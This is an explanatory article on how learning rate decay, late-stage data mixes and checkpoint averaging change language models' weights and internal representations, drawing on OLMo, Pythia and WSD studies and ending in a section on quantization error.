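# How learning rate annealing and late-stage data mixes change a language model's internal representations

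## Learning rate decay, late data mixes and how researchers look inside a model

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Learning rate annealing, or learning rate decay, means making those adjustments smaller in the last part of training, usually until they reach zero. In most current models, developers also change the data during this period, cutting the share of ordinary web pages and adding selected text, mathematics, code and worked instructions. Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025) survey this practice in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* and treat it as a separate stage between the main pretraining run and the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant.

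Developers adopted this late phase because benchmark scores rise sharply during it, but it also matters to researchers who study the model's internals. To find out whether a model represents harmful intent, for example, a researcher has to examine a particular saved copy of the weights (a checkpoint). If the late phase rearranges the internals, findings from an earlier checkpoint may not apply to the model that people use. Researchers would then also want to know whether the smaller updates or the new data caused the change.

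### Weight updates and schedules

For each weight w, the training program computes a gradient g, the rate at which the loss (the prediction error) would rise if w increased slightly. It then adjusts w in the direction that lowers the loss.

w_new = w − η × g

Here η is the learning rate. If a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is 0.2, the new weight is 0.498 with η at 0.01 and 0.4998 with η at 0.001. The same text and gradient produce a step one tenth the size. Most real runs use Adam, which rescales each gradient by running averages of recent ones, so η sets the typical step size even more directly. Many also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), gives the shrinking factor as 1 − 0.1η. Because this factor also depends on η, a learning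 rate of zero stops the shrinking as well as the learning.

A schedule fixes η for every step of the run. Nearly all schedules begin with a warm-up from zero to a peak, often over about 2,000 steps, and then follow one of a few shapes. A cosine schedule falls slowly, then faster, then slowly again. If p is the share of the run completed:

η(p) = η_min + ½ (η_max − η_min)(1 + cos πp)

A linear schedule lowers the learning rate by the same amount at every step. A warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule holds the rate at its peak for most of the run and lowers it only at the end. The table shows the learning rate under these schedules for a peak of 3 × 10⁻⁴, in units of 10⁻⁴ and leaving out the warm-up.

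| Share of run completed | Cosine, to a tenth of the peak | Linear, to zero | WSD, linear to zero in the last tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 25% | 2.60 | 2.25 | 3.00 |
| 50% | 1.65 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 75% | 0.70 | 0.75 | 3.00 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.30 | 3.00 |
| 95% | 0.32 | 0.15 | 1.50 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

Under the cosine schedule, most of the annealing is over three-quarters of the way through training, and two checkpoints from the last tenth of the run differ very little in learning rate. Under WSD, all of the decay happens in that last tenth, so researchers can compare the model before and after annealing by taking one checkpoint just before the decay starts and another at the end.

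Agaram 2.5B, a Tamil-English model, was trained with WSD. In *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan G and Kezendirane (2026) warmed the learning rate up to 3 × 10⁻⁴ over 2,000 steps, held it there until step 82,970, and then lowered it linearly to 3 × 10⁻⁵ over 12,398 more steps. They chose WSD partly because it doesn't fix the length of the run in advance. A developer can take any checkpoint from the stable phase and finish it with a short decay. This also lets researchers run several decays from the same checkpoint.

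Checkpoints from the middle of a run also need careful interpretation, because their loss depends partly on the current learning rate. Walsh and colleagues trained four versions of a model with peak learning rates of 3, 6, 9 and 12 × 10⁻⁴. The higher rates gave a lower loss early on, but the lower rates later overtook them. Starting from each version's checkpoint at 300 billion tokens, the team then decayed the rate to zero over another 50 or 100 billion. All four reached the same training loss, apart from a small lag in the lowest setting, which suggests that the earlier differences in loss came mostly from the learning rate at that point in training.

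Ai2 acted on this in its next model family, Olmo 3. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) warn that the learning rate makes it hard to judge a model's quality mid-run. They note that a 7B model (7 billion weights) can be tested by decaying the learning rate to zero at intervals. This took too much compute for their 32B model, so they averaged the weights of four checkpoints 1,000 steps apart and evaluated the average. If benchmark scores from a raw mid-run checkpoint need such correction, there is little reason to trust internal measurements from the same checkpoint without a similar check.

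### Mid-training in the OLMo models

Several 2024 models, including Meta's Llama 3 405B, had already used a similar last phase. According to Mo and colleagues, Meta annealed Llama 3 405B over the final 40 million tokens while upsampling its highest-quality sources. The OLMo models are more useful for research because Ai2 publishes the data and intermediate checkpoints as well as the recipe.

OLMo 2 was trained in two stages. The first takes 90 to 95% of the computation, and over 95% of its data is web pages. For the 7B model, Walsh and colleagues planned a cosine schedule over 5 trillion tokens with a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, but stopped it at about 4 trillion, where the formula puts the rate near a fifth of its peak. They then lowered the rate linearly to zero over 50 billion tokens of a new mix named Dolmino, which combines strictly filtered web text with academic papers, encyclopaedia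 articles, question-and-answer pairs, instruction data and a lot of synthetic mathematics. They ran this anneal three times, each with the data in a different order, and averaged the resulting weights. For the 13B and 32B models, they ran three anneals of 100 billion tokens and one of 300 billion, and each released model is the average of all four.

This stage raised the 7B model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 24.1 to 67.5. The repeated anneals also give a rough idea of how much the results vary by chance. Ettinger and colleagues later scored each of the 7B anneals separately on a group of mathematics benchmarks and got 40.4, 41.4 and 40.8, compared with 12.7 for the checkpoint before the anneals. Reordering the data changed the score by up to a point, while the stage as a whole raised it by about 28. Researchers could use probes to make the same comparison for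 the model's internal representations, which few other public runs allow.

OLMo 3 is trained in three stages: pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mid-training on 100 billion, and a long-context extension on 50 billion (7B) or 100 billion (32B) that trains the model to handle much longer inputs. Learning rates below are again in units of 10⁻⁴.

| OLMo 3 stage | Learning rate, 7B | Learning rate, 32B | Context length | Merged checkpoints |
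|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3.0 falling to 0.30 | 6.0 falling to 0.62 | 8,192 tokens | None |
| Mid-training | 2.07 falling to 0 | 2.07 falling to 0 | 8,192 tokens | 32B: mean of two full runs with different data orders |
| Long-context extension | 2.07 falling to 0 | 2.07 falling to 0 | 65,536 tokens | 32B: mean of the last three checkpoints |

In OLMo 3, the learning rate jumps at the start of mid-training, about sevenfold for the 7B model and just over threefold for the 32B, then falls to zero. It climbs back to 2.07 × 10⁻⁴ over 200 steps for the long-context stage and falls to zero again. Ettinger and colleagues also report training temperature, which they define as the square of the learning rate divided by the batch size in tokens. For the 7B model, mid-training starts at 2.05 × 10⁻¹⁴, nearly the pretraining peak of 2.15 × 10⁻¹⁴. The final pretraining settings work out at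 about 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁶, so training temperature rises almost a hundredfold at the stage boundary before the anneal lowers it. A comparison of the last pretraining checkpoint with the finished mid-trained model therefore spans both the rise and the fall.

The released 32B model was merged by averaging weights, so its exact weights never occurred at any step of any run. An early trial of merging brought no similar gain for the 7B model, so its mid-trained checkpoint comes from a single run, and the two models differ in merging as well as size.

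Roughly a third of the OLMo 3 mid-training mix is web pages and scientific PDFs, which the team kept to avoid too abrupt a shift in the data. Code and synthetic mathematics make up about a fifth each, question-and-answer pairs 14%, step-by-step reasoning traces 8% and instructions 6%. Small details of the mix can have large effects. In one trial anneal, the team left in the special markers that separate turns in a chat, and the model began printing them in its answers. Its GSM8K score dropped from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the scoring program could no longer parse the answers. When the team wrote the same chat layout in ordinary text, the score was 46.02.

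### Pythia, a run without a late data mix

Pythia, a set of models from the research group EleutherAI, is older and weaker than the OLMo models, but it is valuable here because its training had no curated final stage. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, all trained on the Pile, a collection of English text. Each model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, in the same order, while a cosine schedule lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its peak. The team saved 154 checkpoints per model: the untrained weights, ten from early steps spaced by doubling, and one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000.

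A change between two late Pythia checkpoints therefore cannot come from a new kind of data, but it could come from the falling learning rate or from further training, since both continue throughout the run. Biderman and colleagues found that after step 65,000, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on tasks whose terms were frequent in the training text. This link was largely absent before that step and in smaller models. The learning rate was then at about 61% of its peak, and nothing in the training recipe changed at that step, so models can reorganise without the start of a new training stage.

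Biderman and colleagues also trained a second model at every size on a version of the Pile with near-duplicates removed. That version has only 207 billion tokens, so these models start a second pass through the same text about two thirds of the way through training. The team found no sign that the repetition hurt benchmark scores, but researchers studying late changes in the deduplicated models should account for when the second pass begins.

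Two by-products of the project come closer to a controlled experiment. In a preliminary release, the learning rate for the 6.9B and 12B models decayed to zero. The team later retrained both with a minimum learning rate of a tenth of the peak and left the old versions online. Apart from a faster implementation of attention, this is the only listed change to those two sizes, so the pairs nearly isolate the effect of how the schedule ends. The team reran its analyses on the new models to check that its findings held. It also retrained some models with most masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones in the last 7% or 21% of training. This lowered bias scores on a targeted benchmark without a major loss in general text prediction, which directly shows that a late change in data alone can shift behaviour.

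Researchers disagree about whether late data affect a model more than early data. Biderman and colleagues found that a passage's position in the training order did not affect how likely their Pythia models were to memorise it. Ettinger and colleagues took the opposite view and focused on mid-training when removing leaked benchmark questions, citing earlier results that memorisation is strongest near the end. The two groups could both be right about their own setting, since Pythia trains on the same kind of text throughout and its learning rate never reaches zero.

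### Reading a model's activations

As a model processes text, each token carries a vector, which is to say a list of numbers, from layer to layer. Every layer adds its output to that vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Its values on a given input are activations. In OLMo 2 each layer makes two additions:

h = x + RMSNorm(Attention(x))

h_out = h + RMSNorm(MLP(h))

Here x is the vector that enters the layer. Attention moves information between tokens, the MLP (or feed-forward layer) works on each token separately, and RMSNorm rescales a vector to a standard size. In the 7B model, the residual stream holds a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token, and each of the 32 layers adds to that vector twice, for a total of 64 additions. Biderman and colleagues used a variant in which attention and the MLP work in parallel on the same x, which is one reason to be careful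 when comparing layers across suites.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to read a property from a model's activations. In a toy example, the residual stream has only two numbers. Three true sentences produce the activations (6, 1), (2, 3) and (1, 2), and three false ones produce (0, 1), (0, 3) and (3, 2). The true sentences average (3, 2) and the false ones (1, 2). Subtracting the false average from the true one gives (2, 0). This is a direction, meaning a vector in activation space associated with a concept, in this case truth. A simple probe multiplies each activation by that direction, number by number, and adds the results. The true sentences score 12, 4 and 2, and the false ones 0, 0 and 6.

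Researchers usually grade such a probe by AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Of the nine possible pairs of a true and a false sentence, the true sentence scores higher in seven, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Probe error is 1 minus AUROC, or about 0.22. Random guessing gives 0.5 on both measures. In practice, researchers grade a probe on sentences that weren't used to train it, because a classifier with thousands of inputs can fit almost any training data.

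Suppose further training does nothing except swap the two numbers. The true sentences now produce (1, 6), (3, 2) and (2, 1), and the false ones produce (1, 0), (3, 0) and (2, 3). The old probe still uses the first number, so its AUROC falls to exactly 0.5. A new probe fitted to the new activations gets 0.78 again, because the swap removed no information. Reusing an old probe therefore tests whether the direction has stayed the same, while fitting a new one at each checkpoint tests whether the information is still there. Both tests are useful, but a report that a probe "broke" during training can mean either that the direction changed or that the information was lost.

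A probe can be accurate even if the model doesn't use the information it detects. Researchers test whether the model uses it by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs and checking whether its behaviour changes. For example, adding (2, 0) to the original false sentence at (0, 1) moves it to (2, 1), among the true sentences. If the model then treats the sentence as true, the direction has some influence on its output. If its behaviour doesn't change, the probe may have picked up a by-product that the model doesn't use.

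Researchers use other tools to study parts of the network. A circuit is a set of attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) and feed-forward layers that together produce a given behaviour. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) located circuits at each of the 154 Pythia checkpoints. One of its tests compared "The keys on the cabinet", after which "are" should be likelier than "is", with "The key on the cabinet", after which "is" should be likelier. The study left out OLMo because some of its checkpoints were missing at the time, so much of the evidence on circuits during training comes from models with no late data mix.

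A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very long learned list. These directions are called sparse features, and each is active on few inputs and ideally has a recognisable meaning. A crosscoder learns one shared list for several checkpoints, so researchers can see which features appear, persist or vanish. Other measures summarise whole sets of activations. For example, CKA scores how similarly two models arrange the same inputs, and effective rank roughly counts the dimensions that the activations fill.

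### What changes at a stage boundary

Suppose a freshly fitted probe has an AUROC of 0.78 on the last pretraining checkpoint of OLMo 3 7B and 0.90 on the mid-trained model. Between the two, the learning rate rose sevenfold and then fell to zero, the data changed, the batch size halved, and the model saw another 100 billion tokens. Any of these could account for the difference. The move from mid-training to the long-context stage adds an eightfold increase in context length, new scaling for the signals that encode each token's position, and a rule that stops tokens from attending to unrelated documents. The data change less in this move, since 66% of the tokens in the long-context stage still come from the mid-training mix.

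In Kumaresan and colleagues' model, Agaram, training loss drops at the start of the decay stage. They write that the learning rate began to fall, the data changed and the context length doubled all at the same time, so the loss curve cannot show how much each contributed. The number of datasets went from 63 to 27, and instruction sources, which had been absent before, supplied 23% of the tokens. The losses before and after the change were also measured on different text, which makes even the size of the drop hard to interpret.

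Mo and colleagues argue that data, schedule and context length depend on one another, and that mid-training can be understood only through their combined effect. That view is reasonable for a developer who wants a strong model, but it helps little if someone has audited one model and wants to know whether the findings would still hold if the data mix changed and the schedule stayed the same.

Researchers can separate the effects of decay and data by holding one of them fixed, as developers already do when they choose their data. Walsh and colleagues took the OLMo 2 7B checkpoint at 4 trillion tokens and ran the same 50-billion-token decay on seven different mixes, including the old pretraining mix. On the old mix, the average on a set of multiple-choice tasks rose from 69.6 to 74.0, while a grade-school mathematics score fell from 28.5 to 27.0. On filtered web text plus mathematics, the multiple-choice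 average reached 75.7 and the mathematics score 52.0. Most of the multiple-choice gain therefore came from the decay and the additional training, while the mathematics gain came entirely from the new data. Someone comparing only the first and last checkpoints would have attributed both gains to "mid-training". The team did not look at activations, but the same design can be applied directly to studying them.

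Some training runs happen to separate these factors. Mo and colleagues report that SmolLM2's developers cut the share of web text from 90% to 75% and added mathematics well before their annealing stage. At those earlier stage boundaries, the data therefore changed without an anneal. The position of the long-context stage also varies between model families. Ettinger and colleagues note that Llama 3.1's developers put it before mid-training, while Qwen 3's developers put it after. A change that appears at the same stage in both families therefore probably does not come from context length.

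The experiments anyone can run depend on which checkpoints are public. Wiggers (2026), in *Introducing Olmicro*, describes Pythia as one of the most widely used suites of its kind. Ai2 released Olmicro on 30 November 2026. It consists of five base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, and Ai2's *Olmicro* collection includes every intermediate checkpoint with the full training state. Because that state includes the optimiser's running averages, an outside group can resume training from a chosen step and change only the schedule or only the data. The table lists the suites whose late stages are described above, as well as Apertus, another open family, whose phases Ettinger and colleagues list and benchmark.

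| Suite | Learning rate late in training | Data late in training | Context length | Public checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M to 12B | Cosine to a tenth of the peak, no separate stage | No change; deduplicated versions begin a second pass at 207B tokens | 2,048 throughout | 154 per model |
| OLMo 2, 7B to 32B | Cosine, then linear to zero in repeated anneals | From over 95% web pages to the Dolmino mix | 4,096 | Thousands of intermediate checkpoints; final models are averages |
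| OLMo 3, 7B and 32B | Cosine, then two separate rises and linear falls to zero | Mid-training mix, then the same mix with long documents added | 8,192, then 65,536 | All intermediate checkpoints and the end of each stage |
| Apertus, 8B and 70B | Decay in two phases | Long documents added in the last phase | Extended in the last phase | Ends of the last three phases, at least |
| Agaram 2.5B | WSD, linear to a tenth of the peak | 63 datasets reduced to 27, with new instruction data | 4,096, then 8,192 | Final base and chat models |

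## What a falling learning rate does to the weights

When developers train a model with a WSD schedule, the loss falls slowly for most of the run and then drops steeply once the decay begins. The drop also appears when the data mix stays the same, so a better mix can't be the whole reason. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* that the model makes progress at the high learning rate, but random jolts to the weights keep the loss up until the decay reduces them. Much of the later work builds on this explanation.

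### A river between steep walls

A model's weights can be treated as a point on a landscape with one dimension per weight, where the height of the ground is the loss. Wen and colleagues place this point in a deep valley with steep walls and a river that runs gently downhill along the floor. Each batch of text gives only a noisy estimate of the gradient. At a high learning rate, this noise bounces the point between the walls and keeps it well above the river most of the time, but the gentle slope still carries it downstream. At a low rate, the point stays near the river but moves downstream slowly. A WSD schedule keeps the rate high to move the point downstream, then decays the rate to let it settle toward the river.

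The formal definition uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which records how sharply the ground curves in each direction. The river is a curve along which the gradient points in the direction of least curvature. Every other direction counts as wall. For a straight river and a small, constant learning rate, Wen and colleagues prove that

expected loss = L(x) + (d − 1)ησ²/2 + a small error

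Here x is the point on the river that the weights have reached, and L(x) is the loss there. The number of weights is d, the learning rate is η, and σ² is the variance of the gradient noise in each of the d − 1 directions across the river. The middle term, the hill term, is the extra loss from being up on the walls. If d = 101, σ² = 2 and η = 0.001, the hill term is 100 × 0.001 × 2 / 2 = 0.1. If η is 0.0001, it is 0.01, so cutting the learning rate tenfold lowers the loss by 0.09 even if the weights move no further downstream.

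The steepness of the walls does not appear in the hill term. For a single wall direction with curvature λ, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the average squared distance from the river in *Extra-Merge* as ησ²/(2λ − ηλ²), or about ησ²/(2λ) when η is small. A steeper wall keeps the weights closer to the river, but the loss also rises faster with distance (as ½λ times the distance squared), and the two effects cancel. This leaves ησ²/4 per direction, half of Wen and colleagues' figure, so the 0.1 in the example is better read as a rough estimate. In both calculations, the hill term is proportional to η.

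The distance travelled downstream is roughly the sum of the learning rates at every step so far. Suppose the river drops by 1 for each unit of distance. Another 100 steps at η = 0.001 lower the loss by 0.1 and leave the hill term unchanged. If the developer instead decays the rate linearly to zero over those 100 steps, the weights travel half as far, which lowers the loss by 0.05. But if the walls are steep enough for the weights to settle in time, the decay also removes nearly all of the hill term, which lowers the loss by about another 0.1, for a total of about 0.15. Wen and colleagues' proof for the decay phase uses a slightly different schedule, in which 1/η grows by the same amount at each step. The bound on the hill term also shrinks in proportion to the current rate under that schedule.

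Wen and colleagues explain the valley shape by the fact that some next words are nearly certain while others are wide open. In a toy language of cities and residents' names, they showed that the total curvature of a city's share of the loss, at the best fit, equals 1 minus the sum of the squared name probabilities. This curvature is 0.18 for a city where 90% of residents have one name and 10% another, and 0.9 for a city with ten equally common names. Uncertain predictions therefore form the steep walls of the valley, and near-certain facts form the river.

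The team then fine-tuned GPT-2 on sentences of this kind, with and without learning rate decay. Decay helped more in cities with more varied names (a rank correlation of 0.388), but results for predictable cities were slightly worse than with a constant rate. The correlation is modest and the language is artificial, but the results suggest that decay refines probabilities more than it adds facts.

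### Evidence for the valley

The most direct test measures the loss at points on the straight line between two checkpoints' weights. Wen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights at a constant learning rate for 25 billion tokens. Between the checkpoints at 20 and 25 billion tokens, the loss fell and then rose, as it would if the two lay on opposite walls of a valley. They then went back to the 20-billion-token checkpoint and decayed the learning rate over the next 5 billion tokens. This time, the loss fell smoothly along the line from the start of the decay to its end. Both branches used the same corpus, so the difference comes from the learning rate.

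Belloni, Noci and Orvieto (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay*, repeated the test on a language model with 160 million weights and an image classifier with 334,000, and found the same two shapes in both. An image classifier doesn't predict words, so the predictability of words can at most partly explain the valley.

They also used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, to see which way the weights move. In each phase, the main direction accounted for at least about 40% of the variance among checkpoints. On its own this means little, because even a random walk in many dimensions has about 60% of its variance in one direction. Their comparison with curvature is more informative. They took the main directions of movement from the last fifth of the stable phase and the first fifth of the decay, and multiplied each by the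 Hessian at the checkpoint where the decay began. In both models the result was larger for the decay direction, so the weights move along more sharply curved directions early in the decay than before it, as they should if they are descending from the walls.

Larger batches average over more text, so they reduce gradient noise without changing the learning rate. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used this to test the noise explanation in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, mainly on models with 93 and 170 million weights. They either cut the learning rate η sixteenfold or raised the batch size B sixteenfold at the same point in training, and the loss curves nearly coincided. Cutting η fourfold and raising B fourfold together gave almost the same curve, but a fourfold cut in η alone did not. On this evidence, the ratio η/B governs the loss late in training.

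In OLMo 3 7B, the ratio of learning rate to batch size (η/B) jumps about fourteenfold at the start of mid-training. A checkpoint from early mid-training should therefore be higher on the valley walls than the last pretraining checkpoint, regardless of the change in data.

### Averaging checkpoints instead of lowering the rate

If the weights bounce around the river, the average of several checkpoints should be closer to it than a typical single checkpoint. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) traces the idea of averaging checkpoints to work by Polyak and Ruppert around 1990.

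Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM* (short for warmup-stable and merge), show with a little algebra why averaging resembles decay. Start from a checkpoint θ₀ and let training subtract three successive updates, g₁, g₂ and g₃, saving a checkpoint after each. The mean of the four checkpoints is

θ₀ − (¾ g₁ + ½ g₂ + ¼ g₃)

In an equal average of four checkpoints, the earliest update between them keeps three quarters of its size and the latest keeps a quarter, roughly as if the developer had lowered the learning rate linearly. Unequal weights can approximate other learning rate schedules. To leave update i with a share wᵢ of its original size, the developer gives checkpoint i a weight of wᵢ − wᵢ₊₁ in the average.

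The algebra is exact, but it treats the updates as fixed. In a real decay, smaller steps would lead to different weights, and so to different gradients. Tian and colleagues also assume the updates are independent and ignore the optimiser's running averages. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the report on the Ling 2.0 models, describes the two methods as theoretically equivalent, which is a stronger claim than the derivation supports.

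In *Extra-Merge*, Zhou and colleagues prove that averaging N checkpoints cuts the expected squared distance from the river at the bottom of the valley to about 1/N of a single checkpoint's, if the checkpoints are far enough apart for their bounces to be independent. In the worked example, the mean of ten checkpoints would have a hill term of about 0.01, the same as with a tenfold lower learning rate. But averaging also blends the checkpoints' positions along the river, so the mean lies upstream of the newest checkpoint.

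Their experiments on a small GPT-2 fit this. On the line between two neighbouring checkpoints, the loss dipped in the middle, but between two neighbouring averages of eight checkpoints it fell steadily. They also report that five successive averages lie almost on a straight line, with over 94% of the variance in one direction. Smoothing alone could produce this, although they argue it wouldn't. Each average shares seven of its eight checkpoints with the next, and the same procedure applied to a pure random walk in many dimensions would put about 96% of the variance in one direction.

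Two 2025 studies of large language models suggest that averaging checkpoints can work well as a substitute for annealing. In *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a ByteDance model with 13 billion weights, of which it uses 1.3 billion per token, and split the training into two branches at 1.4 trillion tokens. One branch kept a constant rate and the other annealed, each for another 250 billion tokens. Early on, the averaged constant-rate checkpoints scored well above the annealed branch on benchmarks, and by the end the two were comparable. For a model with 100 billion weights, averaging stable-phase checkpoints raised the score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 54.3 to 61.6. But at 204 billion tokens, when the weights were still changing quickly, averages over widely spaced checkpoints did worse than the latest checkpoint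 alone.

Tian and colleagues started from a model that had already seen 10.2 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate. They trained it on another 400 billion tokens of high-quality data, either with a decaying rate or with a constant rate and averaging. Both branches used the new data, so the comparison isolates the treatment of the learning rate. Averaging gave a higher average benchmark score than decay (63.95 against 62.67), but also a higher loss (0.697 against 0.675). Tian and colleagues take this as a sign that the averaged model generalises better. They may be right, but they report the best checkpoint from each branch, and a small difference between best scores is weak evidence of better generalisation.

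In the same study, most of the gain came from the first few checkpoints, as expected from a 1/N rule. Over a window of 80 billion tokens, the average score rose from 60.33 for a single checkpoint to 62.77 for two, 63.36 for four and 63.78 for eight, then fell slightly to 63.63 for sixteen.

Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping (2025), in *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They tested seven tasks, including translation, speech recognition and medical imaging, with heavily tuned settings. Averaged weights from a long run performed much like a run with a shorter decay, so averaging could stand in for decay during training. But when they removed the schedule and relied on averaging, the final result was worse on every task except medical imaging, where results varied a lot between runs. None of the tasks was pretraining a general language model. For that,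 *Anytime Pretraining* (2026) reports that a constant learning rate with averaging comes close to a tuned cosine schedule at 150 and 300 million weights.

Averaging is therefore a good approximation to annealing and may match it on benchmark scores. It does not fully replace annealing across tasks, and it gave a higher loss in the one direct comparison of loss at scale. Methods that feed the average back into training, such as the schedule-free optimisers that *Through the River* (2025) analyses in river-valley terms, might close the gap. But Ajroldi and colleagues tested only averages that leave the training path unchanged.

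If averaging and decay remove the same noise, doing both should help little more than doing one. Tian and colleagues found no improvement from averaging checkpoints within a decay, or from decaying an averaged model. Ajroldi and colleagues saw the benefit of averaging shrink as the final learning rate approached zero. For *Extra-Merge*, Zhou and colleagues averaged ten late checkpoints of Pythia 12B, whose learning rate at step 140,000 is close to its minimum, and gained only 0.19 points on average across four benchmarks. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) tried several averages after annealing and found none that was consistently better.

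Developers still release averaged models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that the final base model was an average over 500 billion tokens of training, even though the run had a full decay. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a base model made by averaging the last six checkpoints, which were about 1.6 billion tokens apart, with more weight on the later ones. Anyone auditing such a model needs to examine the averaged weights.

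### Where the theory falls short

Wen and colleagues' theorem covers plain stochastic gradient descent, while nearly all language models use Adam, with momentum and weight decay. It assumes a straight, one-dimensional river, equal noise in every direction across it and none along it. It also needs a clear gap between the curvature of the river and that of the flattest wall. *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) extends the theory to momentum. In the simplified model of *Mpemba Effect in Large-Language Model Training Dynamics* (2025), the steepness of the walls varies along the river, and the noise then affects movement downstream as well. That matters because Belloni and colleagues found that sharpness rises during the decay, whereas walls of fixed shape would keep it constant. (Sharpness also bears on how well a model survives quantization.)

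The prediction about travel downstream has less support than the hill term. If distance is the sum of the learning rates, a run with four times the learning rate should go about four times as far. But in Walsh and colleagues' four OLMo 2 trials, the run with the highest peak learning rate ended only slightly ahead, after decay, of the run with the lowest, which had a quarter of that peak rate.

A rival explanation involves no river. Belloni and colleagues discuss work by Schaipp and colleagues, who found that the WSD loss curve closely follows a standard bound for convex, or bowl-shaped, problems. When Belloni and colleagues checked a weak form of convexity along the training path, it held at nearly every point in both of their models. The interpolation tests can't distinguish the two explanations, because a bowl would also produce a dip between two checkpoints on opposite sides. In both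 explanations, smaller steps let the weights settle.

The theorem also assumes a single fixed loss function, which is a more important limitation for mid-training. A developer who switches to a new data mix as the decay begins changes the loss landscape, so the river and the walls move. The loss then falls both because the weights settle on the valley floor and because they move towards a different floor, and the theorem can't be used to separate the two effects.

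### What to expect inside the model

None of these studies fitted probes before and after a decay, so we can only infer how representations change from how the weights move. The simplest inference is that decay removes noise from features the model already has. If so, a direction that represents truth, for example, would exist before the decay and stay the same during it, while probe error fell. A probe fitted before the decay would still work afterward, and averaging stable-phase checkpoints would produce a model much like the decayed one.

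Decay might also allow new features to form, because some arrangements of weights may lower the loss only if the weights hold their values more precisely than the bouncing permits. Belloni and colleagues interpret their curvature result similarly, suggesting that smaller steps let the weights follow sharp directions that they could not follow before.

The batch-size study gives this second possibility a mathematical form. Zhou and colleagues derive that, in the long run, training favours the basin (a low region of the landscape) with the smallest value of

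F = L + (τ/2) log det H

where L is the loss at the bottom, τ is a noise level proportional to η/B, and log det H is larger for narrower basins. Suppose a narrow basin has a loss of 2.00 and a log det H of 10, while a wide one has a loss of 2.05 and a log det H of 0. At τ = 0.02, F is 2.10 for the narrow basin and 2.05 for the wide one, so training favours the wide one. At τ = 0.002 the values are 2.01 and 2.05, and it favours the narrow one. A model that moved between basins in this way could well represent things differently afterwards. A short decay may not leave time for such a move, though, and the smooth fall in loss that Wen and colleagues found between the start and end of their decay suggests that the weights stayed in one connected region.

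Researchers could test the two possibilities by comparing three models from the same run and the same data: a stable-phase checkpoint, an average of several such checkpoints, and a decayed model. If a probe does badly on the single checkpoint but well on the other two, bouncing was probably hiding the feature. If it does well only on the decayed model, the decay probably did more than remove noise. Averaging also mixes checkpoints from different positions along the river, so a small difference between the averaged and decayed models would not distinguish the two possibilities.

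The little direct evidence available shows no simple pattern. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) compares models whose learning rates ended at different values. Decay to zero consistently gave a lower loss than decay to a higher minimum, but the similarity between last-layer representations showed no consistent trend. Neither did the evenness of the unembedding matrix, which turns the final vector into token scores. Both measures are coarse, and a single direction could become much easier to read without changing either.

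## How learning rate decay affects quantization and fine-tuning

SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion weights, was trained on about 11 trillion tokens with a WSD schedule that held the learning rate at 2 × 10⁻⁴ for most of the run. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) rounded the weights of successive checkpoints to 4 bits and measured how much the loss rose. This quantization error grew quickly at first, then stayed roughly flat through the constant phase, which ended at 10 trillion tokens according to a figure caption and 11 trillion according to the text. Once the learning rate began to fall, the error climbed far above any earlier level, even though the loss before rounding fell as usual.

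This matters for interpretability because people often round a model's weights to save memory, fine-tune the model, or do both before using it. A probe fitted to the base model may then have to work on the altered one.

### Rounding the weights

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Suppose a group of weights lies between −0.75 and 0.75. Four bits allow 16 evenly spaced values, 0.1 apart, so a weight of 0.48 becomes 0.45. Two bits allow only −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75, so the same weight becomes 0.25, and the rounding error grows from 0.03 to 0.23. Most methods round small groups of weights separately, so that one very large weight doesn't stretch the spacing for all the others. As GPTQ, the main method in these experiments, rounds weights, it also adjusts the remaining ones to offset the errors so far.

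Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues define quantization error as

loss after rounding / loss before rounding − 1

If rounding raises the loss from 2.00 to 2.10, the error is 0.05.

In OLMo 2, the error from 3-bit rounding grew slowly under the cosine schedule and jumped during the short linear anneal. The data mix also changed at that point, so the jump may have come from the schedule, the new data, or both. The pattern was less regular in some other public models. Apertus, for example, had large, fluctuating errors from the start, though they still increased as the learning rate decayed.

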